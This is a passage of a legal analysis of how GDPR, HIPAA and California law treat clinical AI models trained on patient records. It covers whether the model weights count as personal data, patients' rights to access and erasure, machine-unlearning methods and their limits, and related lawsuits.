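| Model | Veale, Binns and Edwards | Hamburg authority | EDPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score with five coefficients | Usually not personal data, since no attack recovers a record | Not covered | Usually anonymous |
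| A classifier that stores its records | Personal data | Not covered, and its reasoning about tokens would not apply | Personal data, unless the stored records are anonymous |
| A text model for the hospital's own staff | Personal data if an attack works | Not personal data | Probably personal data for the hospital, unless tests show otherwise |
| The same text model, published | Personal data if an attack works | Not personal data | Personal data unless extraction is insignificantly likely for every patient |

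#### A score with five coefficients

The hospital fits a formula to all 200,000 records to flag patients at risk of a long stay. It has a starting value and four more coefficients, for age, emergency admission, surgery and diabetes. Suppose 30,000 of the patients have diabetes. If one of them stayed 20 days longer than the group's average, removing her record would change that average by about

20 / 29,999 ≈ 0.0007 days

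The diabetes coefficient would change by a similarly tiny amount, and the hospital prints that coefficient to one decimal place, so the formula is almost certainly the same with or without her record.

A small formula can still fail. Suppose the hospital replaces diabetes with the rare blood disorder, which only one patient has:

days = 2 + 0.04 × age + 1.2 × emergency + 3 × surgery + 9 × blood disorder

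The last coefficient depends only on her record, so least squares, the usual fitting method, sets it to reproduce her stay exactly. Anyone who knows that she was 45, came in as an emergency and had no operation can calculate that she stayed 2 + 1.8 + 1.2 + 0 + 9 = 14 days. Although the formula has only five numbers, it is personal data about her if the user can tell who she is.

#### A classifier that stores its records

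A nearest-neighbour classifier stores patient records rather than training on them in the usual sense. When a doctor enters a new patient, it finds the five most similar stored patients and takes a majority vote of their outcomes, for example to predict whether the new patient will return within a month. The file that the hospital would sell is therefore a table of patients, which a buyer can open and read without using Veale and colleagues' attacks.

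The model is anonymous only if the stored records would be anonymous on their own. If the company keeps the file and lets buyers see only the vote, each record contributes at most one vote in five, which reveals much less. But the file is still personal data for the company if the company could identify patients from it.

#### A text model for the hospital's own staff

The EDPB would like authorities to check, among other documents, an analysis of the ratio between training data and parameters. The five-coefficient score has 40,000 patients per coefficient, while a text model with 8 billion weights trained on the same patients would have 40,000 weights per patient. Most of those weights store general language, so the ratio alone doesn't show that the model has stored details about individuals, but it has ample room for them.

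If only employees can use the model, the EDPB allows an authority to consider fewer kinds of attack than for a public one. But employees are also well placed to exploit it, because they know patients and can see parts of their records. For example, a clerk who is curious about a neighbour's illness could type a few details into the drafting tool. If the tool completes the neighbour's history, he has bypassed the access controls. The tool may not log what he types, even if the record system logs every chart he opens.

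The weights are therefore probably personal data for the hospital, unless its tests find no such leaks. The hospital already protects the summaries, so it can treat the weights as another confidential file, with the same restrictions, and include them in its impact assessment. The Article 9 exception it used for training may cover keeping and using the model for the same research, but routine drafting on the wards is a different purpose and needs its own justification.

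A claim of anonymity that depends partly on restricted access holds only while access stays restricted, even if tests support it. The EDPB says a security incident can require a new assessment. If someone steals the model's weights, the hospital has to assess whether patients are now identifiable, and may have to report a breach of data it had previously considered anonymous.

#### The same model, published for download

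Publishing the model doesn't change its weights, so the Hamburg authority's answer stays the same. The EDPB's assessment changes considerably, because an unknown number of people could now try an unknown range of methods to extract data. Besides the clerk, these people include the woman's employer, her insurer, journalists, and researchers who extract training data professionally. Because they have the weights, they can run as many prompts as they like without anyone noticing.

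The hospital would have to show that none of these people is reasonably likely to obtain any patient's data. The Yale results make this hard to believe for a large text model fine-tuned on full discharge summaries. The hospital might succeed with a smaller model, or with heavily edited summaries. Another difficulty is that developers of open models do not control what others do with them. *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models*, from the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators that includes the ICO, advises developers to consider this when their open models are trained on personal data.

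When a hospital publishes a model, its assessment on the day of release also has to allow for the methods people will have years later, because it can't withdraw copies that strangers have already downloaded. With an internal model, the hospital can retest every year and withdraw the model if a new attack succeeds.

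## How US law treats training and the trained model

HIPAA lets a hospital train a model on its own patients' records without asking them, as long as the model serves the hospital's own operations. For most other purposes the hospital needs the patients' written authorisation, a waiver from a review board, or records that no longer identify anyone. These rules, which were not written with AI in mind, are fairly clear about training but much less clear about whether the finished weights can be protected health information (PHI).

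### Routes to a training set

The Privacy Rule bans every use or disclosure of PHI that it doesn't expressly permit or require, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Outside those permissions, the hospital in the example must get each patient's authorisation. It could try five routes.

| Route | Must patients agree? | Main limits | Can it lead to a product for sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care operations | No | The work must serve the hospital itself | Not on its own |
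| Research with authorisation | Yes, in writing | The form must describe the use | Yes, if the form covers it |
| Research with a waiver | No | A review board must approve it | Doubtful if the weights contain PHI |
| Limited data set | No | Research, public health or operations only, under a data use agreement | Only if the purpose and the agreement allow it |
| De-identified records | No | None under HIPAA | Yes |

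To grant a waiver, the board must find that the study poses no more than minimal risk to patients' privacy. The researchers must plan to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early as possible, and promise in writing not to reuse the PHI or pass it on, except for a few purposes such as oversight of the study. They must also show that they could not practicably do the study without the waiver or without PHI. Contacting 200,000 former patients for permission is hardly practicable, but the researchers don't need PHI if de-identified summaries would train an equally good model.

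HIPAA may stop applying to the summaries once researchers have them. A university with both a hospital and a computer science department can choose to become a hybrid entity, in which only the parts doing HIPAA-covered work must follow the Privacy Rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, the hospital must then treat the department much like an outside organisation. If a review board lets the department have the summaries, the Privacy Rule generally doesn't cover the department's copy, and patients have to rely on the promises the researchers made to the board.

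### Where operations end

Health care operations include quality improvement, staff training, business planning and general administration. The definition, in 45 CFR 164.501, covers only a hospital's own activities that relate to its work as a provider. Research is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, meaning knowledge useful beyond the hospital. A quality improvement study counts as operations only if producing such knowledge is not its primary purpose.

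A tool that drafts summaries for the hospital's own wards fits this definition well. It may save doctors time and catch omissions, and the hospital doesn't have to show that it could not manage without the tool. This puts American hospitals in a much easier position than European ones, which would struggle to use the GDPR's health care exception for the same project.

If the hospital's staff plan a study to find out, for everyone's benefit, whether such tools tend to omit drug allergies, they are doing research. Publishing the results doesn't by itself make a project research, because an internal project can also produce lessons for others. The hospital usually judges its own primary purpose without an outside check, and it has an incentive to describe a borderline project as quality improvement.

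A commercial product does not fit easily into either category. Selling software to other hospitals is not part of caring for patients or running the hospital. If the company tested the product in a genuine study, that work could qualify as research, because HIPAA's definition of research includes development, testing and evaluation. Routine updates to keep customers satisfied would not qualify.

The hospital might train the model for its own wards in January and sell the weights in June. The training would still be lawful if the hospital intended only internal use at the time. If the weights were PHI, the sale would require the patients' authorisation unless an exception to the ban on selling PHI applied.

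### How much of each record

When the hospital uses PHI for operations or for research with a waiver, it must make reasonable efforts to use only the minimum necessary. This limit doesn't apply to uses that patients have authorised. Where it does apply, the hospital can't use entire medical records unless it can justify needing all of them. A drafting tool needs the clinical account of each stay, but not telephone or insurance numbers.

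The number of patients is harder to limit because models usually improve with more data, as Comet's developers found, but the hospital could measure the benefit. If the tool omits an important fact from 12% of drafts after training on 50,000 summaries, 10% after 100,000 and 9.9% after 200,000, the last 100,000 patients' summaries added very little. But a small average gain might include a large one for rare disorders, so the hospital could reasonably keep those summaries. The woman with the rare blood disorder would then be in the training set because her record is unusual, which may also make the model more likely to memorise it.

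HHS issued a final rule amending the Privacy Rule in November 2026. *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (Alder, 2026) describes its aims as better care coordination and stronger patient rights, and *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (Hughes, 2026) reports that patients should get their records faster. Before the final rule came out, *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) predicted a new exception to the minimum-necessary rule for disclosures involving health plans for care coordination and case management. Such an exception would help an insurer arrange a patient's care but would not give a developer more training data.

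### Payment for records

A hospital may not sell PHI without the patients' authorisation, which must state that the hospital will receive payment. A sale is any disclosure in return for something of value from the recipient. HHS has interpreted this to include non-cash benefits, so disclosing the summaries in return for a free licence to the finished model could count as a sale.

One exception to HIPAA's ban on selling PHI lets a hospital charge a reasonable fee to cover the cost of preparing and sending data for research. If that costs $40,000, the hospital can charge a company that amount, but not $2 million, even if the summaries are worth that much. A limited data set is still PHI, so the ban applies to it too. The hospital can sell de-identified summaries at any price, which gives it a strong financial reason to de-identify them even when its own project doesn't require it.

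### What the software company may do

If the company trains the model for the hospital, it is a business associate and may use PHI only as its contract or the law allows. The contract generally can't permit anything that the Privacy Rule would forbid the hospital to do, so a contract clause can't let the company freely use identifiable summaries for its own products.

HIPAA makes two exceptions to that limit. The first is that a contract may let the company use PHI for its own "proper management and administration". This phrase more naturally describes things like keeping accounts and meeting legal duties than improving products, though companies sometimes argue that it covers that too. Training a new commercial product seems well beyond it.

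A contract may also permit data aggregation, which means combining PHI from several covered entities for analyses that relate to their own health care operations. If five hospitals hire the company, it could combine their summaries to train a tool that all five use. This exception does not clearly allow the company to sell the tool to a sixth hospital.

De-identification gives the company much more freedom. Creating de-identified data counts as one of the hospital's operations, and the hospital can allow the company to do it even if the hospital will never use the result. HHS takes the view that a business associate needs permission in its contract to de-identify data. With that permission, the company can de-identify the 200,000 summaries, keep them after the contract ends and train as many products on them as it likes. Without it, de-identifying the summaries is a misuse of PHI, even if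 nobody could identify a patient afterwards.

Much therefore depends on one clause in a contract that patients never see. The hospital could refuse the clause, limit it to certain products or ask for a lower price in return, but the woman with the blood disorder has no say in the decision.

### *Dinerstein v Google*

The best-known American lawsuit over training on patient records never reached a final ruling on whether sharing the records was lawful. In 2017, the University of Chicago, its medical center and Google began a research partnership to build models that would help reduce readmissions and predict future medical events, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2020). The university gave Google the records of all adult patients treated at its hospital from 2010 to 2016, and described those records as de-identified.

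Matt Dinerstein, one of those patients, brought a class action alleging that the university had not redacted the records adequately (Mondaq, 2020). The records still contained doctors' notes and the dates of patients' visits. According to Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023), he also alleged that the medical center had improperly sold the data and that Google could combine them with its other information to identify the patients. For example, a phone's location history might show who was at the hospital on a given day.

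HIPAA doesn't let patients sue, so Dinerstein relied on Illinois consumer law, breach of contract, unjust enrichment and invasion of privacy, among other claims. The district court dismissed the case in September 2020. On 11 July 2023 the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the dismissal, but for a different reason, holding that Dinerstein lacked standing to sue in federal court, which requires a concrete injury. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023) summarises the decision, and the docket on PacerMonitor shows that the judges changed the judgment to a dismissal for lack of jurisdiction.

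The appeals court's ruling shows how hard it is for a patient to sue over a risk that nobody has yet exploited, but it doesn't approve the data sharing. Dinerstein had not plausibly alleged that Google had identified him or was about to. A patient whose history appeared in a model's output at another hospital would have a better argument that she had suffered a real injury, but she would first have to find out that it had appeared there. State courts also have their own standing rules, and some are easier for plaintiffs to meet.

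### Suits from 2025 and 2026

Newer cases rely on other laws as well. In February 2025 the health AI company Tempus AI bought Ambry Genetics, a genetic testing firm, for $600 million. Several class actions followed, and in April 2026 they became a single complaint, *Farrier v Tempus AI*, in the district court that had heard Dinerstein's case. According to the HIPAA Journal's *Healthcare AI Firm Sued Over Alleged Unlawful Disclosures of Genetic Data* (2026), the plaintiffs object that Tempus used Ambry's database, which held genetic information on hundreds of thousands of people, to train AI models, and that it supplied data to other companies in deals worth $1.1 billion.

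The plaintiffs rely on the Illinois Genetic Information Privacy Act, which lets people sue for fixed sums, and on other state laws. They also reject Tempus's claim that it shares only de-identified data, arguing that nobody can de-identify genetic information. HIPAA's Safe Harbor list of identifiers doesn't mention DNA, but its last item covers any other unique identifying characteristic. If the court accepts the plaintiffs' argument under state law, companies that train on de-identified genetic data could face similar suits even if they have followed HIPAA.

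Companies can also get training data by buying a business that holds it, as the purchase of Ambry illustrates. The ban on selling PHI has an exception for the sale or merger of a health care business when the buyer is, or will become, a covered entity. But permission to take over a business doesn't necessarily include permission to use its records for a new purpose. The law firm Proskauer advises companies that buy another firm for its data to confirm, before the data are transferred, that patients have given legally effective authorisation. It warns that they may otherwise face claims under HIPAA and the FTC Act.

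Other recent suits concern AI in hospitals but not training. In April 2026, patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare for using Abridge without their consent (TechTarget, *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*, 2026). Abridge records consultations and drafts notes. The company signs business associate agreements (Becker's Hospital Review, *Ambient AI lawsuit highlights importance of patient consent*, 2026). Such an agreement can satisfy HIPAA without satisfying a state law on recording conversations. The HIPAA Journal describes a suit over AI recordings that relies on the federal Wiretap Act and state privacy law and does not allege a HIPAA violation.

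MPR News' *Lawsuit alleges Mayo Clinic cuts corners with AI* (2026) reports that a former director of research operations at the clinic has sued over its AI work, claiming that it put speed before accuracy and endangered patients' privacy. Employees may be better placed than patients to bring such problems to court, because they can see how a hospital trains its models.

### Are the weights PHI?

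HIPAA's definition covers health information in any form or medium, which is broad enough to include a file of numbers. The table shows how the definition applies to two versions of the hospital's text model.

| Step in the definition | Trained on identifiable summaries | Trained on de-identified summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Is it information in some form or medium? | Yes | Yes |
| Did it come from a provider or another listed source? | Yes, the hospital's clinicians wrote the summaries | Yes |
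| Does it relate to a patient's health or care? | Yes for memorised passages, no for general patterns | The same |
| Could it identify her? | Yes, if the model can output her name with her history; otherwise it depends on the details | Presumably not, if the hospital de-identified the summaries properly |
| Likely result | PHI if the weights hold such a passage | Not PHI, with some exceptions |

#### A model trained on identifiable summaries

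The main argument against treating weights as PHI is that they summarise many patients without describing any one of them. Hospitals have long published survival rates and risk scores derived from PHI, and nobody regards these figures as a patient's record. The argument is convincing for a formula with five coefficients fitted to 200,000 people, but it fails for a text model that completes a few ordinary words with a patient's name and telephone number, as in a scenario that Tonekaboni and colleagues describe.

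They classify that incident as a disclosure of PHI. The output is easy to classify because it is readable text about an identified patient. If the name and number came from the model's weights, the weights must have held that information in some form before anyone typed the prompt.

HHS's treatment of encrypted files supports this conclusion. In its cloud computing guidance, HHS treats a company that stores encrypted PHI as a business associate even if the company has no key. Information can therefore remain PHI even when its holder can't read it. The analogy to a trained model is imperfect because a key recovers an entire encrypted file, while prompts recover only parts of some training records. Still, it suggests that spreading a patient's details across billions of weights doesn't remove HIPAA's protection.

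The guidance also points to a difference from EU law, where coded data can be anonymous for a recipient who can't identify anyone, under the *SRB* judgment. HIPAA has no such general rule for a business associate, so the company wouldn't be free of its duties just because its engineers don't know the hospital's patients.

The hospital could try to de-identify the weights. Safe Harbor doesn't suit them well, because nobody can search the file for names and delete them. Expert Determination is more promising, since an expert could run extraction tests and assess what a buyer could realistically learn. A low average risk may not be enough, as under the EDPB's test, because the regulation concerns the risk of identifying "an individual" whose information is in the data. On a natural reading, that includes the woman with the blood disorder.

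If the weights are PHI, the company can't sell them to other hospitals without the patients' authorisation, unless an exception to the sale ban applies. It also has to protect them under HIPAA's security rules. If the weights went to a buyer that HIPAA doesn't bind, the hospital or company that supplied them might have made an unlawful disclosure.

#### A model trained on de-identified summaries

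Properly de-identified summaries are not PHI, so a model trained only on them starts outside the Privacy Rule. The model may still memorise the woman's unusual history. But HIPAA already allows anyone to publish the de-identified summary containing that history, so it would be odd if the weights had stronger protection than the summary.

This conclusion could fail in three ways. First, the hospital's software may have missed some names, and the summaries containing them never met the Safe Harbor standard. Second, a buyer may fine-tune the model on its own identifiable notes, so that the new weights hold PHI even though the old ones did not. Third, a hospital that re-identifies a patient must treat the information as PHI again. If one of its haematologists recognised a patient in the model's output and wrote her name beside the text, the note would be PHI, but every copy of the weights would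 not necessarily become PHI too.

### The proposed Security Rule

HHS came closest to answering the question about weights in a proposal to update the Security Rule, the part of HIPAA's regulations on protecting electronic PHI (ePHI). In *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information*, published on 6 January 2025, HHS stated that HIPAA protects "ePHI in AI training data, prediction models, and algorithm data" when a covered entity or business associate maintains it for covered functions, such as providing care.

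The more natural reading of the statement is that if a model contains ePHI, HIPAA protects that ePHI just as it would in a database. The statement could also mean that every prediction model trained on patient records is protected. On the narrower reading, HHS accepts that a model can contain ePHI but gives no test for deciding whether a particular model does. The Hamburg authority, by contrast, denies that language models can contain personal data.

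HHS warned that training AI on patient data could lead to unlawful uses and disclosures, because generative AI tools had already produced names and personal information from their training data. It expects a hospital's risk analysis to consider how much ePHI an AI tool can access and who receives the data and the output. The proposal would also require a written inventory of technology, in which HHS would expect the hospital to list any AI software trained on ePHI.

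HHS adds in a footnote that an organisation keeping ePHI for research under a waiver or similar permission is not performing a covered function. This might mean that a hospital's research model falls outside the statement even if its clinical model is covered. However, the definition of PHI does not exclude research records, so the hospital would be unwise to treat the footnote as a general exemption.

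The statement has limited legal weight because it appears in the preamble, which explains the proposal, and not in the text that would become law. But HHS presented it as an account of how the existing rules apply, after an advisory committee asked for clarification. A hospital under investigation could expect the Office for Civil Rights to take a similar view, although a court might not.

HHS has not finalised the proposal. In July 2026 it moved the target date from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work as a long-term action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm expects HHS to adopt only some of the changes. EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) confirmed in November that the final rule was no longer on the department's current agenda. One obstacle is the cost of compliance, which HHS estimated at about $9 billion in the first year. Hospitals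 already have to analyse risks to ePHI, but the inventory is not yet mandatory.

### When tests show that a model repeats records

Tonekaboni and colleagues argue that evidence of a model reproducing patient information could cast doubt on whether a hospital meets Safe Harbor's actual-knowledge condition, but they acknowledge that it is unclear how the condition applies to models.

Much depends on what a test has found. Three results from the hospital's model would have different consequences:

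- **The model repeats part of a summary without a name.** The hospital now knows that its model memorises text. It doesn't necessarily know that anyone could tell whose text it is, so this alone probably isn't actual knowledge.
- **The output contains a patient's name from the training data.** The hospital has learned that it failed to remove a listed identifier. The summary didn't qualify for Safe Harbor in the first place, whatever the hospital knew at the time.
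- **A tester matches the output to the woman's posts in an online patient group.** The hospital has specific evidence that someone can identify her. It would be hard to deny actual knowledge after reading the tester's report.

A test of the hospital's own model on its own patients provides much more direct evidence than the general studies that HHS's guidance lets hospitals disregard. This distinction gives hospitals a perverse incentive not to test, because a hospital may lose Safe Harbor if it tests thoroughly but can keep it if it never tests.

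Timing is also unclear. Suppose the hospital releases the summaries in March and learns in September that the woman is identifiable. The March release was probably lawful, but the hospital would have trouble relying on Safe Harbor for another release in October. The condition doesn't clearly require the hospital to recall the model from buyers. Because the condition refers to the covered entity's knowledge, a company that finds a leak might be tempted not to tell the hospital. A contract could address this by requiring the company to report its test results.

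The Congressional Research Service notes that some people consider Safe Harbor's list of identifiers outdated and asks whether it needs an update. A longer list could cover details such as social media names, but a distinctive medical history could still identify a patient. Expert Determination works better for such histories because the expert can consider test results and limit how long the opinion applies.

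### Returning or destroying a model

The company's business associate contract with the hospital must require the company to return or destroy all PHI it still holds "in any form" when the contract ends, and to keep no copies, if that is feasible. This duty clearly covers the summaries and the company's backups. Whether it also covers the weights depends first on whether they contain PHI.

The company would argue that it received summaries and created something new, and that general medical patterns don't belong to the hospital. That argument works if the model has memorised nothing about particular patients. But if the model can reproduce the woman's discharge summary, the company has kept a partial copy of the summaries, and the words "in any form" make it hard to treat the weights differently from a backup.

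It is harder to determine whether destruction is feasible. If the company trained the model only for this hospital, it can delete the model. If it stored the fine-tuning as a small set of weights separate from a general model, it can delete those weights. But if it trained one model on summaries from 20 hospitals and one contract ends, destroying that hospital's PHI could mean retraining the model without that hospital's records. HIPAA sets no cost above which destruction is no longer feasible.

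If destroying the PHI isn't feasible, the company must keep protecting it under the contract and limit further use to the purposes that make destruction infeasible. If the other 19 hospitals need the model for their patients, the company might be able to keep running it for them. It would have a much weaker case for selling the model to new customers, because those sales don't make destruction infeasible.

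The parties can avoid most of this dispute by stating in the contract what happens to the weights. They could agree that the company will delete them, hand them over, or keep them only after an expert has tested them. But they can't agree that PHI in the weights doesn't count as PHI. The FTC has ordered some companies to delete models, but under consumer protection law, not this HIPAA duty.

### California's AB 1008

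California addresses the status of models more directly. AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which gives people rights over the personal information that many for-profit businesses hold about them. Under the amendment, personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including compressed or encrypted files and AI systems that can output personal information.

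Under the law, a model can contain personal information even if its weights are unreadable, but not every model is personal information. A system that can output a patient's history may contain information about that patient, but the patterns it learned about warfarin are still general knowledge. The law doesn't specify how likely the output must be, or whether a model counts if only a specialist with the right prompt could extract anything.

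AB 1008 has little effect on hospital models because of exemptions elsewhere in the CCPA. The CCPA exempts PHI that a covered entity or business associate collects under HIPAA, as well as patient information de-identified by one of HIPAA's methods. If the company holds the weights as PHI, the first exemption probably applies. If it trained the model on properly de-identified summaries, it can claim the second.

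Information loses the second exemption if someone re-identifies it, and California generally forbids people to re-identify such data. A model that outputs enough to identify the woman with the blood disorder is therefore unlikely to count as de-identified information. But a company could argue that the training data met HIPAA's standard and that one recognisable output doesn't change the status of the whole file, and the statute doesn't resolve that dispute.

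AB 1008 matters more for health data that HIPAA never covered. If a Californian enters the same diagnosis in a diet app and the app's owner trains a chatbot on users' entries, neither exemption is likely to apply. A business large enough for the CCPA to cover can't answer a request about her data by saying that a model contains only numbers.

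## Patient rights, deletion orders and models trained unlawfully

Suppose the woman with the rare blood disorder learns from a hospital newsletter that her discharge summary was used to train a model. She asks the hospital and the software company what they hold about her, then asks them to erase it. The GDPR gives her a right to both, with exceptions. HIPAA lets her see her records but gives her no right to have anything erased.

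### Her request for access

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a hospital must tell a patient who asks whether it processes her data, what for, how long it plans to keep them and who receives them, and give her a copy. It has one month to answer, and two more if the request is complex. In *FT v DW* (C-307/22, 2023), a patient in Germany suspected a dentist of malpractice and asked for the records, but the dentist wanted the patient to pay for them. The CJEU held that patients can have a first copy free without giving a reason.

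The hospital therefore has to send her the discharge summary and tell her that it put a copy in a training set. If she asks who received her data, the hospital normally has to name the recipients, as the CJEU held in *RW v Österreichische Post* (C-154/21, 2023). The software company is a recipient if it received the summaries. If the model's weights hold data about her, the hospitals that bought the model are recipients too.

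If a model's weights are anonymous, a patient has no right to anything from them. If they contain data about her, she is entitled to a copy of those data, but not to the whole file. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, would be a 16-gigabyte file that she couldn't read. Releasing it might also expose other patients, whose rights are protected by Article 15(4) of the GDPR. The hospital could more usefully prompt the model with parts of her summary and send her what it adds.

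The company may not be able to do this, because it may never have seen her summary. Under Article 11, a company that can show it can't identify her doesn't have to act on her request unless she supplies information that lets it identify her. She could send it her discharge letter, and its engineers could then run the same test. But she would have to give the company the medical history she wants it to erase in order to find out what its model contains about her.

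### Her request for erasure

A hospital can refuse to erase a patient's medical record while national law requires it to keep one. In Germany, for example, doctors must generally keep records for ten years after treatment ends. That duty doesn't cover a copy in a training set. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, the hospital must erase the copy if it no longer needs it, if the patient withdraws the consent the hospital relied on and there is no other legal ground, if the hospital used the copy unlawfully, or if the patient successfully objects to its use.

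The patient can object under Article 21 if the hospital's legal basis is a public task or legitimate interests. She has to give reasons related to her own situation, and her rare disorder is a good one. The hospital must then stop using her summary unless it has compelling grounds that override her interests. It can also refuse if it is using the summary for research that is necessary for a task in the public interest.

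If the weights hold data about the patient, storing them is processing, so the same grounds for erasure apply to them. Article 17 has no general exception for data that are technically difficult to erase. The hospital must also tell every recipient of the data about the erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the company has published the weights, it must take reasonable steps to tell others who process the data that she has requested erasure, but it can't make them delete their copies.

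The EDPB suggests some measures that go beyond these duties and can help a developer that relies on legitimate interests. One is to let people report that a model has repeated their data and explain how they got the output, so that the developer can reproduce it and look for a way to remove the data. This would help a patient whose friend had seen her history in a draft, but it depends on someone noticing the leak.

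### Research and withdrawn consent

A hospital can refuse to erase a patient's data if doing so would make its research impossible or seriously impair it. This is hard to show for one summary out of 200,000, but easier in a study of twelve patients with the same disorder, where removing one patient would remove about 8% of the data. Under Article 89, EU or national law may also limit the rights to access, correction, restriction and objection on similar conditions.

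These exemptions cover research, but not the later use of what it produces. Once the hospital starts using the model routinely on its wards, or the company sells it, they can no longer refuse her request on the ground that a study needs her data.

If a patient withdraws her consent after training and the weights are anonymous, the hospital can keep the model and has to deal only with the training copy of her records. If the weights hold data about her, the hospital is still processing those data and can't simply switch to another legal basis. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a scenario in which patients who agreed to medical research withdraw consent after a hospital has contributed their records to a commercial model. By then the records have influenced the weights and are difficult to remove. A consent form could at least warn patients about this.

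### The narrower American rights

HIPAA gives patients access to PHI in a hospital's "designated record set", which includes their medical and billing records and any other records the hospital uses to make decisions about individuals. A copy made to train a model probably falls outside this set, because engineers use the copy to adjust the model's weights, not to make decisions about patients.

According to HHS guidance, the designated record set includes records used to make decisions about any individual, not only the person requesting access. If the weights hold the patient's PHI and doctors rely on the model's drafts when they treat other people, her lawyer could plausibly argue that the weights belong to the set. Even if the argument succeeded, she would gain little, because a hospital that holds the same PHI in two places has to produce it only once, and this hospital has already given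 her the summary.

She can ask the hospital to correct her record, but it can refuse if the record is accurate and complete. She can also ask for a list of certain disclosures from the past six years. The list leaves out disclosures for health care operations, so it wouldn't show that the company trained a tool for the hospital's own wards. The list should include disclosures for research under a waiver.

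A patient who signed a research authorisation can revoke it in writing, except to the extent that the hospital has already relied on it. HHS guidance lets researchers keep using information they have already collected if they need it to preserve the study's integrity. A model trained before she revoked could therefore stay in use in that study. She would have a stronger right against a diet app that holds her diagnosis, because Washington's My Health My Data Act lets consumers demand deletion.

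| Where the information is | Access under the GDPR | Erasure under the GDPR | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her medical record | Yes | Not while the law requires the hospital to keep it | Access and correction, no erasure |
| The training copy | Yes, unless a research exemption applies | Yes, if she has a ground and no exemption applies | Probably no right to either |
| Anonymous weights | No | No | No right to either |
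| Weights that hold data about her | Yes, to the data about her | Yes, on the same conditions as the training copy | Access arguable, no erasure |
| A draft about someone else that contains her details | Yes, from the hospital that holds it | Usually, because that hospital has no reason to keep them there | No erasure, but possibly notice of a breach |

### Removing one patient from a model

The surest way to remove a patient's summary from a model's weights is to delete it from the training data and train again. A hospital that fine-tuned a general model can keep that model and repeat only the fine-tuning. Suppose each round of fine-tuning costs €50,000 and 40 patients a year ask for erasure. Retraining after every request would cost €2 million a year, while handling the requests in monthly batches would cost €600,000.

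Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that takes less computation in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). The developer divides the records into groups, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If the hospital used 20 groups of 10,000 summaries, it would have to retrain only the model trained on hers, which would take about a twentieth of the computation. This suits classifiers better than models that write text, because classifiers' votes are easy to count. Each model is also trained on fewer records, and large models trained on few records tend to memorise more of them.

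#### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning changes the finished weights without starting again. One common method reverses the training step for the text to be forgotten, so that a weight *w* becomes

*w* + η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *L* is the loss on her summary and η sets the size of the step. Ordinary training subtracts this term to make her summary more probable, and unlearning adds it to make the summary less probable. If the developer goes too far, the model also gets worse at writing about other patients, so many methods keep training it on the remaining records at the same time.

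Recent research gives good reason to doubt that this removes the information. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues took models that had gone through unlearning and stored their weights with less precision, as companies routinely do to save memory. Before the reduction in precision, models unlearned with methods designed to preserve general usefulness retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Storing each weight in four bits raised this to 83%.

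This is probably because unlearning changes each weight only slightly, and four bits can represent only 16 values. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.413 to 0.409 and the nearest available value to both is 0.4, rounding erases the change. A hospital that bought the full-size model and compressed it to run on its own computers could therefore restore the woman's history without meaning to.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed. They then tested whether the models recovered other removed facts that could not be guessed from the first group. The models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Anyone who downloads published weights can try the same attack.

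*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2026) reports that when a developer makes a particular answer less probable, the probability often moves to rephrasings of that answer. A model might stop producing "bleeding after a tooth extraction" and produce "haemorrhage following dental surgery" instead. It would pass tests that look for the original words while still revealing the same information about the patient.

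None of these studies used hospital records, and newer methods may do better. The hospital could check its result by comparing the unlearned model with one trained without her summary. The two should give similar probabilities both to her original text and to paraphrases of it. A much lower probability for her text from the unlearned model would also be suspicious, because it suggests that someone deliberately suppressed the text. But a hospital able to train the comparison model could use that model instead.

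#### Output filters

A filter checks the model's text and blocks anything that matches her details. The company can install it in a day, and it may stop most accidental leaks on the wards. However, it leaves the weights unchanged, and Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that users may get around it with repeated or adapted prompts. The company would also have to store her name and diagnosis in the filter, even though she has asked it to erase her data. If the weights hold data about her, a filter reduces the harm but doesn't fulfil her request.

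### When the training itself was unlawful

Her request concerns one summary, but the data protection authority might find that the hospital had no legal basis for training on any of the 200,000 summaries. The EDPB's 2024 opinion addresses what happens to the model in that case under its fourth question. The answer covers a missing legal basis under Article 6 but doesn't analyse other infringements, such as failing to inform patients.

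The authority can fine the hospital, restrict the processing for a time or order it to erase the data it used unlawfully. If the hospital can't erase only that data, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. In choosing a measure, the authority may consider factors such as the risks to patients, the seriousness of the infringement, the amount of data involved, what is technically and financially feasible, and whether the hospital could fix the problem by retraining. The authority can act even if no patient has asked for erasure.

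National law may impose further restrictions. In Italy, nobody may use personal data that an organisation has processed in breach of data protection rules. An Italian hospital might therefore have to stop using a model that contains such data before the data protection authority orders it to.

#### The same controller keeps using the model

In the first scenario, the model holds personal data and the hospital that trained the model keeps using it. If the authority orders the hospital to delete the unlawfully processed data, the hospital can't keep processing those data in the model. Without such an order, whether the hospital may keep using the model depends on the case, including whether training and use serve separate purposes. If the hospital relies on legitimate interests for the use, the unlawful training weighs against the hospital in the balancing test, because patients would not expect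 it to keep benefiting from that training.

#### Another controller deploys it

In the second scenario, the model holds personal data and another hospital buys it. The buyer is responsible for the lawfulness of its own processing, so it can't rely entirely on the seller's assurances. The EDPB expects it to check whether the model came from unlawful training. For this model, that would mean asking:

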